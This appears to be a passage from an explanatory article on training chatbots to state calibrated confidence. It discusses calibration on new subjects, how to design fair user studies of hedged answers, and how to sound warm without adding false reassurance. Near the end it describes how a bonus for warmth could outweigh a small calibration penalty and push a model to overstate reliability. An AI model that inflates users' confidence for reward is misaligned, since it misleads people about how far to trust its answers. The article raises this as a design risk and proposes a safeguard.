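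Calibration may also fail on new subjects. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the model's calibration error rose from 0.03 on the trained task to 0.21 on the others, though it was still much better calibrated than the model trained only for right answers. When it gave several conflicting answers to a question from another test, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%. Its discrimination hardly fell, from 0.69 to 0.68, so it could still rank its answers about equally well even though its confidence figures were wrong. A developer can correct that kind of error by grading a sample of answers in the new subject and adjusting the figures to match.

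Other methods have carried over better to new material. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions from a single set and saw similar faithfulness on all ten sets. Band and colleagues' model, trained on trivia, also wrote better calibrated biographies than the models it was compared with. The large misses on obscure facts in He and colleagues' tests are harder to fix. Their model was wrong on more than nine in ten of these questions and couldn't recognise which answers were right, so it should have declined nearly all of them, but it had not learned to do so.

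### A fair test with people

Most of these methods have succeeded on automated measures. To find out whether the methods help users, researchers would need to measure people's decisions and give everyone the same right and wrong answers, so that only the delivery differs.

The effect of hedges is harder to measure than the effect of tone, because a good hedge appears mostly on wrong answers. Comparing hedged answers with plain ones would mix two effects, since hedges lower trust in general and also point to particular errors. A study can separate these effects by adding another group that sees the same hedges placed on answers at random. If people do as well with random hedges as with hedges on the answers they were meant for, the information in the hedges made no difference.

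In this invented example, half of a chatbot's answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half have a 50% chance. A right decision earns $1 and a wrong one loses $1. Participants can also pay 50 cents to look up the answer, which guarantees them a net gain of 50 cents. Suppose they follow every answer that sounds sure and look up every hedged one.

| Wording | What participants do | Average earnings |
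|---|---|---|
| No hedges | Follow every answer | 40 cents |
| Hedges on half the answers, at random | Follow half, look up half | 45 cents |
| Hedges on every answer | Look up every answer | 50 cents |
| Hedges on the doubtful half | Follow the good half, look up the rest | 65 cents |

Even random hedges improve decisions here, because following this chatbot blindly is worse than checking. If researchers compared only the first and last rows, they would attribute the whole 25-cent gain to honest wording, although people would have gained 10 cents if the chatbot had hedged every answer. The ranking would change if the chatbot were more accurate or checking cost more, so researchers should vary both.

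Tests of whether people heed a model's stated uncertainty should have real stakes, because people who lose nothing by a mistake have little reason to pay attention to a hedge. Participants should also be able to act on their doubt, for example by looking up the answer or declining to answer. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments had no such option.

The test should last for weeks, and participants should get feedback as late and as rarely as they would in ordinary use. Each participant should keep the same version throughout, since someone who has seen shuffled hedges may learn to ignore good ones. At the end, researchers could let participants try a chatbot that sounds more confident, then choose which one to use for a final paid round. That would show whether people leave a model because it is honest about its uncertainty, and whether those who leave earn less as a result.

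Studies should mainly measure how much people earn compared with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same answers and hedging, as Guo and colleagues propose, rather than how much people trust or agree with the chatbot.

### Warmth without reassurance

The same test could include warm and neutral versions of every answer, to find out whether a model can sound warm without making its answers seem more reliable. In principle it can, because it can show concern for the person without sounding more certain about the claim. A chatbot might tell a worried user, "I can see why this is bothering you. It's probably a harmless rash, but I'm only about 70% sure, so ask a pharmacist today." The reply "Don't worry, it's only a rash" is also friendly, but it reassures the user with a claim that the model can't support.

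Training a model to express confidence accurately won't by itself make it polite. When asked when the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' model gave the correct month, stated 100% confidence and added "Duh". The researchers note that users may find this tone annoying, and they leave training for both calibration and politeness to future work.

A developer could build on the two-stage method of Liu, Caciularu and colleagues by first fixing the confidence of each sentence, then having a second model make the wording warmer without changing those figures. The developer would need to check the rewrite, since friendlier wording can soften a correction. Each reader could then see either the neutral or the warm version and estimate the chance that the answer is right. If the average estimate is 70% for the neutral version and 80% for the warm one, the warmth has added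 reassurance.

Adding a bonus for warmth to a listener-based reward would be riskier. With a squared penalty, raising a reader's estimate from an accurate 70% to 80% lowers the reward by only 0.01 points, so even a tiny bonus for warmth could outweigh that loss. A safer rule would reject any warm version of an answer that changes readers' estimates by more than a set amount, then choose the warmest of the rest.
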